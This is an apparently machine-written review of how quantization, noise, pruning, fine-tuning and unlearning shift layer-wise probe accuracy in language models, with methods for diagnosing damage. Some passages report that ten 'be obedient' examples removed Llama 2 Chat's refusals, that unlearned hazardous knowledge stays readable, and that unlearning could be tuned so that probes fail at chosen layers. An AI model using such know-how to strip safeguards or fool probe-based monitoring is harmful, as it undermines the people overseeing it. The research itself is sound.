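Severe damage to a model can leave a probe's score almost unchanged. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) added random noise to every weight of a partly trained OLMo3-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 times the typical size of the weights.

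A probe was trained on the undamaged model to predict, from the prompt alone, how likely the model was to solve a problem. The same probe was then applied to the noisy versions without retraining.

| | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's actual score | 0.498 | 0.459 | 0.292 |
| Score predicted by the probe | 0.516 | 0.504 | 0.456 |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.760 |

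With the stronger noise, the model lost about 40% of its score, while the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.029. The same problems probably remained relatively easy or hard for the model, which would keep the probe's ranking mostly correct. The predicted score was 0.456, far above the actual 0.292. A stable AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model is undamaged.

The experiment doesn't produce a curve by depth, because its probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states from all 32 layers together. On the undamaged model, a version limited to the first 16 layers reached 0.773, so the full probe could have kept most of its accuracy even if the noise had done much more harm in the second half of the network. The full probe also couldn't adapt to the damage as a new probe at each layer could.

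Linear probes would also have been a poor way to look for an inverted peak here. On the undamaged model, a linear version of the predictor averaged an AUROC of only 0.581 and was at chance on some tasks. With so little linearly readable signal, there would have been hardly any peak for the noise to move.

### Lesions and pruning

Lesions damage a chosen part of a network. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer, in five models with about a billion parameters each. A separate language model then checked the lesioned models' text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

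Lesions in early layers caused relatively more problems with grammar and meaning, while lesions in the late-middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word form. An early lesion corrupts the input to all later layers, so it can disrupt a feature that the model computes much deeper. The result therefore doesn't show that grammar and meaning are easiest to read in the early layers.

These results come from generated text, not from a probe curve. In supporting tests on Qwen2.5-3B, Roll and colleagues also probed for syntax and semantics, and again found that attention and feed-forward lesions had different effects. That finding is about which component was lesioned, not which layer a probe does best at.

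Larger models were harder to disrupt. In a 7-billion-parameter model, lesions in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the effects returned only when several layers were lesioned at once. If the model can compensate so easily for damage to one layer, that damage probably wouldn't invert a probe curve either.

A complete lesion, such as zeroing the whole matrix that writes the feed-forward output, also differs from rounding or noise. The feed-forward part then adds nothing to the residual stream, so it doesn't help build the feature, but it also doesn't obscure what earlier layers wrote. In the toy model, the curve stays flat across layers that add neither signal nor noise, so these lesions should be less likely than coarse quantization to produce a clear shallow peak.

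The clearest example of a failed output with readable hidden states comes from a much smaller network. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a detector that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, mostly kinds of attack. The detector has two convolutional layers and a linear output layer. Biswas removed the smallest 80% of the weights in each layer and fine-tuned the rest.

Overall accuracy fell from 0.708 to 0.552. The average F1 score, which gives all 34 types equal weight, fell more, from 0.542 to 0.271. A type's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the detector finds with how often the detector is right when it names that type.

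He then trained linear probes on the features that feed into the output layer. For every type of traffic that the detector had stopped recognizing, the probe's AUROC was above 0.908. On average it was only 0.007 lower than for the unpruned network. Replacing just the output layer with a newly trained one raised the average F1 score to 0.526, close to its original value.

So the last features still contained most of the information, but the existing output layer could no longer use it. The fault had started in the first layer, which had only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them, which cut off almost half of the layer's filters from the input. Fine-tuning then left wrong averages in a few of the normalization channels that follow. When Biswas protected the first layer from pruning, the average F1 score stayed at 0.529. The probes couldn't show where the fault was, only that information had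 survived.

This result comes from a probe at one layer of a shallow image-style network, so it provides no evidence about the shape of a curve in a language model. It does show that a network's output can collapse without its probe score collapsing. A damaged language model could likewise give useless answers while its probe curve keeps a normal peak.

### How often did a shallow peak appear?

Only Jin et al. and Aiersilan give curves from trained probes for a damaged language model, and neither reports a shallow peak. The table separates their results from those of experiments that measured something else.

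| Study | Damage | Main measurement | Finding about depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 8-bit weights | Probe curves, with and without damage | Accuracy rises later |
| Aiersilan | 4-bit weights | Probe curves, damaged models only | Linear peaks at 0.41–0.71 on the existing benchmarks |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4-bit and 2-bit weights | Logit-lens curves, with and without damage | Weaker middle-to-late signal at 4 bits, none at 2 bits |
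| Hu and Ramachandran | 4-bit weights | Accuracy after restoring layers | Damage spread over many layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Weight noise | One probe on all layers | None |
| Roll and colleagues | Lesions | Symptoms in generated text | Symptoms vary with the lesion's depth |
| Biswas | Pruning | Probes at one layer | Information survives before the output layer |

Aiersilan's twelve linear-probe curves all peak at least 41% of the way through the model. Ordinary 4-bit quantization is therefore unlikely to produce an inverted peak in models of this size, at least when the probe predicts whether an answer is true. There is much less evidence about severe damage, because the experiments that halved a model's score or reduced it to zero didn't include a probe at each layer.

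The 2-bit Llama 3.1 8B would be the most useful model to test because its early layers fail, its later layers can't recover, and part of the original structure remains in the residual stream. An experimenter could train new probes at every layer of both the 2-bit and the original model, using the same prompts and averaging over all tokens. The label should be one that probes predict best from the original model's middle layers, but that can also be partly predicted from the prompt's wording. If the 2-bit curve starts at the original model's layer-0 score and then falls, this would be the first of these experiments to show an inverted peak.

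## What happens to the curve when further training harms a model?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, usually to teach it a task or a way of answering. It can also make the model lose abilities that the new data don't use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or teach it errors from bad data. Unlike rounding and random noise, which change weights regardless of what they do, training changes weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it may harm some layers more than others.

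Further training that harms a model may spare its shallow layers. Gradients start at the output and often weaken as they pass back through the network, so the first layers tend to receive the smallest updates. Changes also accumulate with depth, because each hidden state depends on all the layers before it. If the deep layers are harmed most, the result could resemble case B of the toy model, where surface cues stay readable near the input but the later layers stop building the feature.

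### How much each depth changes

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moves hidden states at different depths. The 15 models had 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters and included transformers, Mamba and a recurrent network. For 290 fixed texts, Billa averaged the hidden states over tokens at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning, then rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference, called the Procrustes distance. This distance grew towards the output in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods.

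Some of those methods help produce the pattern, because the default one used a learning rate that varied with depth and another froze the bottom half of the layers. But the pattern also held when every layer had the same learning rate. The change was more concentrated in some models than in others, with the final layer accounting for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

Billa ran an equal-step control to test whether larger updates near the output explain the pattern. After every training step, the control rescaled each layer's update to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights. The table gives the slope of the distance against relative depth, where a positive slope means that deeper hidden states changed more. SimCSE trains a model to give different sentences clearly different vectors.

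| Model | Predicting tokens: ordinary | Predicting tokens: equal steps | SimCSE: ordinary | SimCSE: equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

In the first three models, the feed-forward part of each layer takes the output of the attention part as its input. Across four training objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for these models. In Pythia and CodeGen, both parts take the same input, and the slope stayed positive in three of eight cases, in one of which it was only 0.018. The difference between the two designs was smaller in models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters.

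Billa takes a surviving slope as a sign that the pattern involves more than gradient size. The slope could still come from accumulation, because even with equal steps in every layer, the deepest hidden states accumulate changes from all the layers before them. The negative slopes are more surprising because they show that some kinds of training change shallow hidden states most once the optimizer stops taking larger steps in the deep layers, so shallow layers aren't protected in general.

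In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared published base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of hidden states differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the weights of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

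They conclude that new information overwrites old features in the top layers, making these the main site of forgetting. The evidence for this is thin. A CKA of 0.94 is still high, and the models they compared aren't damaged. Replacing the first or last fifth of the layers in one version of OLMo2-13B with those from the other lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, which could easily be chance. Their layer-wise "probing" tests how well each layer's output predicts the next token, so it doesn't show whether a linear probe could still read a label such as truth or sentiment.

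### Refitted and reused probes

After fine-tuning, an experimenter can train a new probe on the changed model or apply the one trained before. The two can give very different curves. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the hidden states at one layer, so that h becomes Rh, where R is a rotation matrix. All distances and angles between hidden states stay the same, so the layer has lost no information. A new probe with the weights Rw gives every example its old score:

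$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

The old probe computes w · (Rh) instead. It still looks along the old direction, which may now hold something unrelated to the label.

The next table is a constructed example based on the toy model's intact network, where the hidden states of each class spread equally in all directions. It assumes that fine-tuning rotates the direction between the class averages by an angle that grows with depth. The old probe then measures only the separation along its own direction, which is the full separation multiplied by the cosine of the angle.

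| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0° | 20° | 60° | 70° | 80° | 90° |
| Accuracy, refitted probe | 69% | 76% | 84% | 92% | **93%** | 90% |
| Accuracy, reused probe | 69% | **74%** | 69% | 68% | 60% | 50% |

The reused probes peak at layer 1 and the refitted probes at layer 4, although the fine-tuned network separates the classes as well as before. Fine-tuning usually changes deep hidden states most, so reusing old probes could easily produce a false inverted peak.

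A shift in the average hidden state causes a similar problem. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the average moved by less than 1 unit in most layers, but the shift grew steeply over the last five layers and reached more than 12. If every example shifts by the same amount, a refitted probe can compensate, but the old probe may put nearly all examples in one class even though its AUROC doesn't change.

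Rotating the hidden states doesn't change the accuracy of a probe refitted with the L2 penalty. If each coordinate is standardized first, the accuracy can change, because the rotated coordinates are mixtures of the old ones and have different spreads. This change should be small unless there are few training examples.

CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore rotation, so they resemble a refitted probe more than a reused one. They can still miss the loss of a particular feature, because high-variance directions dominate both measures. A label readable only along a low-variance direction could disappear while the scores barely change.

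### Training on wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of harmful training, because it includes new linear probes at every layer. It compares versions of GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on clean data with versions fine-tuned on data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples contained wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical errors. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

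Wrong labels did the most harm. Reversing 40% of the sentiment labels lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 75.5% in GPT-2, from 94.4% to 57.7% in Qwen2 and from 94.1% to 85.1% in Llama 2. Typing errors in 40% of the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The sentiment probes were also affected. The probe curves for reversed labels lay furthest of all from those of the clean models. The hidden states of clean and noisy models were generally very similar in the early layers and less similar in the later ones, except for translation in Qwen2. The paper concludes that noise mainly affects the layers that carry the most information about the task.

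That conclusion goes further than the evidence. For question answering and translation, the researchers used the logit lens, whose curve tends to rise late because it detects only information that is ready for output. Differences between two models also tend to accumulate with depth. Both trends would appear even if noise didn't specifically affect task information. Hidden states also shifted on test examples where the noisy model still gave the same answer, so a shift needn't mean harm. The small changes in attention were concentrated in the first layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2 rather than the later ones.

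The paper doesn't report an inverted peak. Sentiment would be a poor label for finding one, because probes can often read it from the shallow layers of intact models. It was also the only task for which the paper didn't find that later layers generally do better.

Reversing 40% of the labels may also be a poor way to make sentiment unreadable to a probe. The correct label is still the more common one, so the model can still lower its loss by recognizing sentiment. Training in which a feature doesn't help lower the loss might do more to make that feature unreadable.

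### Fewer directions in the later layers

Developers often fine-tune a model several times in a row. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, ask whether this confines the hidden states to fewer directions. Their main measure is the effective number of directions divided by the number of dimensions in the hidden state. They calculate the effective number from an entropy, as Skean and colleagues do. They also track how strongly hidden states point the same way, how confident the model's predictions are, and how much successive rounds of training reuse the same directions in the weights.

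The table shows one sequence for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column is the model's score on a new task after a small fixed amount of further training.

| After training on | Score on the target tasks | Effective directions, as a share of the maximum | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
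| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The model improved at most of the tasks it was trained on but became harder to teach anything else. A short extra round of training on general instructions raised the share of directions to 0.64 and the last score to 65.2, so the loss was partly reversible. Much of the paper describes how to run and report the analyses, and it gives few of the resulting statistics, so these figures warrant some caution.

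The loss of directions was greatest in the middle and late layers, where it would have to be to cause an inverted peak. In Masarczyk and colleagues' image classifiers, a similar loss accompanied falling accuracy on unfamiliar labels. But a linear probe for a two-valued label needs only one good direction, so a layer could lose a fifth of its directions and still separate true from false statements perfectly if that direction survived.

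Liu, Chen and colleagues list among their measures a linear probe that classifies texts by domain, but they don't report its accuracy by layer. They also found that training on mathematics and code preserved or improved the separation of domains in some layers. The study therefore describes a plausible cause of an inverted peak but doesn't include a probe curve that shows one.

### Behaviour can change long before the hidden states do

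A model can also stop showing an ability while its hidden states still support it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these variants.

The models soon stopped producing the missing variants. But when one appeared in the input, its hidden state was still almost the same as that of an equivalent variant, and the model could still use it to predict what came next. This ability deteriorated only after much more training, in some cases orders of magnitude more. A linear probe gave the same result.

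The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate. Tripling it made the missing variants disappear from the output about three times sooner, but the hidden states deteriorated about nine times sooner. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the updates add up. Updates in a consistent direction move the weights in proportion to the number of steps, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. They conclude that the data quickly remove the variants from the output, whereas accumulated noise in the updates slowly degrades the hidden states. Pulling the weights back towards their original values could prevent this degradation.

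A model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved similarly. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training, but its internal handling of French worsened only after step 100. If French returned to the training data before then, the model recovered immediately. In larger code models, Luo and colleagues found the same delay between output loss and internal decline only in some cases.

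The main measurements come from the last layer, so they don't show how accuracy changes with depth. But if a probe can still read the forgotten feature at the last layer soon after harmful training, the deep layers haven't lost it, and there is no reason to expect the peak to move to the shallow ones. The peak might move after very long training, because the feature might erode in some layers before others.

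Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a similar gap with facts. They taught a model the biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% after those 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the new training. The halves didn't overlap, so the model can't have relearned the tested facts during the retraining.

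They report a comparable result for safety training. After training on ten examples that told it to be completely obedient, Llama 2 7B Chat went from refusing all harmful requests in a test to refusing none. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the model had kept its ability to recognize harmful requests, because the ten refusals might also have taught it to refuse everything.

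The biography experiment is also evidence that harm can reach the shallow layers. The changes in the hidden states seemed to start in the bottom layers and spread upwards, and freezing those layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%. Zheng and colleagues didn't fit probes at each layer, so their results don't show whether the peak moved.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private details or instructions for making weapons. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for the removed knowledge in the hidden states. For each layer, they retrained a copy of the model's output step on 80% of the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten, then used it to answer the other 20%.

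In one example, Llama 2 7B answered 2004 after unlearning instead of the correct 2005, but the retrained output step still produced 2005 from layer 28. Several unlearning methods reduced word-for-word recall of a set of news articles to almost nothing, yet the hidden states of several layers still yielded substantial parts of the text.

This is possible because some changes in the hidden state don't affect the model's output. If moving the hidden state along a direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the probabilities don't change. A new probe can still read information stored along that direction.

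Linear probes can also miss information that remains in a model after unlearning. An unlearning method called RMU had done well in a test that used linear probes to pick multiple-choice answers about hazardous biology. When Reisizadeh and colleagues used their retrained output steps to generate free-form answers, RMU leaked more than some methods that had done worse on the multiple-choice test.

But the amount of leakage is uncertain. One dataset had 400 questions about only 20 invented authors, so a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. The retrained output step could then have learned some of the answers from the training questions. Applying the same procedure to a model never trained on the material would show how much the output step learned this way.

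Retraining the model gives independent evidence that knowledge survived. The unlearning method NPO reduced word-for-word recall of the articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief training on a small part of the forgotten material raised it to 41.5. On factual questions about the news, the hidden states in the final layers revealed more than the output did, whereas an inverted peak would require them to reveal less.

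### Forgetting after the last hidden state

Some forgetting depends on weights that hidden-state probes don't read. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained English-language models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. They then repeated the training while freezing different groups of weights. Freezing part of the output matrix, mostly the vectors of tokens that were rare in the new text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models. Freezing the corresponding part of the input embeddings made almost no difference.

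The output matrix contains one vector for each token. At every training step, the vector of the correct next token moves towards the hidden state and all the others move away from it. If a token never occurs in the new text, its vector only moves away. Its gradients are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimizer, enlarges them when they keep pointing in the same direction, so the vector drifts far.

Editing these vectors after training recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten, which suggests that the rest of the network had changed too. If only the vectors had changed, a probe curve would look normal, as it would after any damage confined to the output matrix.

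Where forgetting occurs also depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the output matrix prevented less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward parts prevented 28% in one model and 40% in the other. Forgetting in the feed-forward parts could change a probe curve.

### Which harmful training could invert the curve?

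None of the studies discussed here reports an inverted peak in a model that further training had broadly damaged. The nearest precedent is an older study by Durrani and colleagues, from 2021. According to Billa's summary, they probed three pretrained transformers and found that linguistic knowledge was spread across the layers before fine-tuning but confined to the lower layers afterwards. An inverted peak requires this kind of change, in which deep layers lose a feature that shallow layers keep. But fine-tuning had adapted those models to new tasks, which isn't the same as broadly damaging them.

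Long training on narrow data is therefore the most plausible cause of an inverted curve. The training would have to continue well after the model's behaviour changes, without requiring the deep layers to keep the probed feature. The label would also have to be partly predictable from the input's wording. Brief harmful training is less likely to invert the curve, even if it ruins the model's answers.

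A developer could also invert the curve on purpose through unlearning. RMU changes the hidden states at layers the developer chooses, and Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method that trains the model until probes at selected layers fail. If the developer selected only middle and deep layers, probes might still detect the forgotten topic in the shallow ones. The curve for that topic would then be inverted, with its peak in the shallow layers, while the curves for other topics could stay normal because the rest of the model still worked.

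## How can one tell a damaged model from a feature computed early?

In this constructed example, model A is intact and has 32 layers, and a probe for whether a statement is true is most accurate at layer 16. Models B and C come from A, but their probe accuracy peaks at layer 4. B is damaged, while C computes the feature early. The table gives probe accuracy in percent on the same 2,000 test statements, with a standard error of about one point for each figure. Each probe uses the average of the hidden states of all tokens in a statement.

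| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 58 | 63 | 75 | **91** | 89 | 86 |
| B, damaged | 58 | **62** | 57 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| C, early-computing | 58 | **90** | 89 | 88 | 86 | 84 |

The peak layer alone can't distinguish a damaged model from one that computes the feature early, because both can have the same peak layer. Other checks can, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

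### Check the measurement

Extraction errors, ties between layers and accuracy curves at chance level can all put a healthy model's peak in a shallow layer. Running the same code on the reference model catches many of these problems. If A also peaked at layer 4 in this run, the code or the dataset would be a better explanation than damage to B.

Some errors, such as values too large for a 16-bit format, affect only one of the models. To test for these, the experimenter can multiply the saved final hidden state by the output matrix and compare the result with the token scores the model produced. If the script saved the state before the final normalization, the experimenter has to apply that normalization before multiplying. A mismatch means the script saved the wrong state. This test covers only the last layer, so the experimenter should also count invalid values at every other layer.

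The shift must also be larger than a new sample of prompts would cause. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, applies this standard to individual neurons in a code model. He generates every set of prompts twice from the same written distribution and uses the difference between the two readings as the unit of noise. In the same model, changing only the proportions of different kinds of prompt typically moved a reading by 2.34 of these units.

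The same approach works for probe curves. The experimenter draws two independent datasets, measures how far the reference model's peak moves between them, and takes the suspect model's shift seriously only if it is clearly larger than that movement. The experimenter also uses the same prompts for both models, since a different mix of prompts could move the peak by itself.

### Compare height as well as depth

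B's peak of 62% is within noise of A's accuracy at the same layer and only four points above the layer-0 baseline. Truth is therefore about as readable in B's shallow layers as in A's, but it doesn't become more readable in B's later layers. C reaches 90% at layer 4, where A has 63%. Since 90% is about as high as A gets at any layer, C must make truth readable earlier than A does.

It is better to compare a model's accuracy at its shallow peak with the reference model's highest accuracy at any depth than with the reference's accuracy at the same depth. A model with faults only in its deep layers has normal shallow layers, so it would match the reference at the shallow peak whether or not the feature is computed early.

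A high shallow peak can still come from a cue in the wording, especially if fine-tuning has made that cue easier to read. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a good test for this, using pairs such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The moral difference in each pair depends on how one mild word combines with the rest of the sentence. The four kinds of pair share almost no contrasting words. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds and tested them on the fourth.

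In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, average accuracy on the held-out kind was 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for a bag-of-words classifier. If C's layer-4 probe passed a similar test, a few telltale words couldn't explain its accuracy. If its accuracy fell to that of the bag-of-words classifier, C would probably have a more readable cue rather than an early computation.

### Innocent causes of a shallow peak

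Lexical cues are the most common cause of a shallow peak other than damage. They usually raise accuracy in the shallow layers of the reference model too, so comparing the two models reveals them. In Leung's sentiment task, for example, a probe on an intact model's embeddings already reached 100% accuracy.

Shifts in peak depth look larger than they are in small models when they are measured as a percentage of depth. One layer is 8% of the depth in a 12-layer model and 3% in a 32-layer one, so a chance move of two layers looks much larger in the smaller model. Roy and colleagues' peaks at 0% and 9% of depth also came from small models with weak curves.

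Distribution shift is a less certain cause, because the evidence for it comes from image models. If unusual inputs are responsible, the peak should return to its usual depth when the experimenter probes ordinary text. A normal curve from the reference model on the same inputs doesn't rule out distribution shift, because those inputs may resemble the reference model's training data but not that of a model with different later training.

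The training method can change the curve too. In *Steering Without Breaking*, the diffusion models SEDD and MDLM share a 12-layer GPT-2 architecture, but sentiment accuracy dipped early in SEDD and rose between layers 0 and 4 in MDLM. SEDD was still below its layer-0 accuracy at layer 6, so probing only that far would have shown a peak at layer 0. The paper suggests that SEDD's training objective first disrupts the separability of the pretrained embeddings and then rebuilds it. An undamaged SEDD could therefore look damaged when compared with MDLM. A suspect model should instead be compared with the model it was made from, using probes across the whole network.

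### Probe several unrelated labels

Broad damage should change the probe accuracy curves for many features, while computing one feature early should change only that feature's curve and perhaps those of a few related features. The experimenter can test this with labels that probes predict best from the reference model's middle or late layers, such as grammaticality, the answer to a multi-step question, and a number hidden in a long text. Labels that normally peak early are less useful for detecting a shift.

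If most of these curves peak early and stay low, broad damage is likely. If only one peaks early, high accuracy suggests that the model computes that feature early, while low accuracy could mean that unlearning removed the label's topic and left the rest of the model working. If accuracy is at chance for every label from the first layers on, the early layers may be broken, or the script may have saved the wrong hidden states.

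Researchers should fix the labels in advance. If each of ten independent labels had a 5% chance of showing a false shift, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

### Test whether the model still works

A damaged model should do worse at something, and the quickest test is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss per token, so a model that always divides its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. A perplexity much higher than the reference model's on the same text is strong evidence of broad damage. A small increase can be harmless, for instance after fine-tuning on a different style of writing.

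Perplexity can miss damage to particular abilities. When Liu and colleagues used a model's loss to predict which problems it would solve, the average AUROC was only 0.58. They compared problems within one model, not damaged models with intact ones, but the result is a reason to run task benchmarks as well.

Behavioural tests can miss damage in late layers. Roll and colleagues found that lesions beyond about 70% of the model's depth had almost no effect on the language symptoms they measured. Such a lesion might still appear in a probe curve as a drop in accuracy near the final layer.

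A model can also have a serious fault when its probe accuracy peaks at a normal depth. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that had learned to misbehave broadly through fine-tuning. Probes for harmful behaviour had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95 and peaked around layers 32 to 48, which the paper describes as the middle of the network.

### Measure similarity to the reference

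If the model does badly, comparing its hidden states with the reference model's at each layer can show roughly where the two diverge. The usual measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is also the measure used for fine-tuned models in the previous section.

The experimenter runs the same n texts through both models, takes one hidden state per text at the same layer, and subtracts each coordinate's average. The next step is to compute, within each model, the dot product between the hidden states of every pair of texts. With Kᵢⱼ for the dot products in the reference and Lᵢⱼ for those in the suspect, linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products:

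$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\, L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Zhou and colleagues used CKA to compare the hidden states of quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B with those of the original at the last token of the subject. Each layer of the 4-bit model still resembled its counterpart in the original, but the 2-bit model retained hardly any similarity.

CKA is misleadingly high when it is computed on too few texts. For two unrelated sets of random hidden states with d coordinates and n texts, it is about d/(d + n). With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.80 for 1,000 texts and still 0.09 for 40,000. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is normally smaller. Shuffling the order of the texts in one model and recomputing CKA shows what score to expect without any real similarity.

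CKA can barely change when a feature disappears. Suppose the hidden state stores a text's topic as ±3 in one coordinate and its truth as ±0.3 in another, with all four combinations equally common. If damage sets the second coordinate to zero, probe accuracy for truth falls from 100% to 50%, but CKA between the original and damaged states is still 0.99995. A low score at one layer doesn't prove that layer is faulty either, because a fault in an earlier layer can change its hidden states even if it works perfectly.

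### Swap hidden states between the models

Patching can distinguish a broken layer from a working layer that receives bad input. The earlier patching examples mostly copied hidden states between two prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this with cross-model patching, which keeps the prompt fixed and copies hidden states from one model into another. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patches one layer at a time between a base model and its tuned version, then measures the change in how much more probable a preferred answer is than a rejected one.

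Copying the hidden states of all tokens after layer l is equivalent to building a hybrid model. Everything the remaining layers compute depends on those states, so the output is the same as if the first l layers came from one model and the rest from the other. The experimenter can therefore search for the fault in two directions:

1. Copy the suspect's hidden states into the intact model after layer 1, then after layer 2, and so on. The task score stays normal as long as the suspect's layers up to that point work. The first layer at which it drops is the first failing layer.
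2. Copy the intact model's hidden states into the suspect in the same way. If the score recovers after layer 8, say, the suspect's layers above 8 still work when they get good input.

As with patching between prompts, recovery from patching after the last layer is uninformative if the two models share an output matrix. In a coarsely quantized model, the score in the first test may decline gradually over many layers rather than drop at a single failing layer.

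Zhou and colleagues copied only one token's hidden state in the 2-bit Llama, which is a weaker test. The other tokens' hidden states were still damaged, so the later layers received mostly bad input. For patches that cover only some tokens or components, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends starting with single layers, because patching several neighbouring layers together can exaggerate their importance.

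The layer that fails in one model may not be the one that fails in another. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) rounded the activations of image classifiers before a chosen layer, after it, or only at that layer. Failure appeared to begin at different points in different models. Some networks with nearly identical scores at full precision performed very differently after quantization.

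Swapping hidden states can fail even between two healthy models. If fine-tuning has rotated the hidden states, neither model's later layers can use the other's states properly, and the score drops in both directions. The suspected model's own task scores are then needed to tell whether it is damaged.

### Measure fragility where accuracy is at its ceiling

On an easy label, a damaged model and its reference might both reach nearly 100% at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much noise a probe can withstand. The experimenter trains a probe on clean hidden states, adds random noise to the test states, and increases the noise until accuracy falls below 60%. With ν for the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, the critical noise at layer l is:

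$$\nu^*_l = \min\{\nu : \text{accuracy of the probe on } h_l + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \nu^2 I)$$

A layer with low critical noise is fragile. In the toy model of two classes a distance Δ apart with spread σ, noise raises the spread to √(σ² + ν²), so accuracy falls to 60% at:

$$\nu^* \approx \sqrt{(1.97\,\Delta)^2 - \sigma^2}$$

With σ = 1, accuracy is 99.9% at Δ = 6 and practically 100% at Δ = 12, a difference few test sets could detect, but the critical noise doubles from 11.8 to 23.7.

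Under the same formula, critical noise grows with the scale of the hidden states, which is a problem when comparing layers. If one layer's hidden states are eight times as large as another's but otherwise identical, Δ, σ and critical noise are all eight times as large, while accuracy is the same.

Reblitz-Richardson found this effect in OLMo-2 1B while probing for morally loaded words. Average accuracy reached 94% by training step 4,000 and hardly changed up to step 36,000, when the late layers withstood 7.1 times as much noise as the early ones. But the typical size of the activations also grew about eightfold with depth. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to the same typical size, the ratio stayed near 2 throughout training. Even that difference may not be real robustness, because rescaling doesn't equalize how the variation is spread across directions.

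Rescaling also matters when comparing two models at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early version of OLMo-2 1B on stories with a moral, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated text. Peak probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases, but the model trained on repeated statements was more fragile, and its activations were about 10% smaller on average. Correcting for size removed about two thirds of the gap in fragility between this model and the one trained on stories, leaving a difference of 0.44 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.91).

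The rescaled measure is therefore safer for comparing a suspect model with its reference. Even with this measure, a fragile feature isn't proof of damage. The experiment showed that the training data can change fragility, but it didn't include models with known damage.

### The remaining readings of the three models

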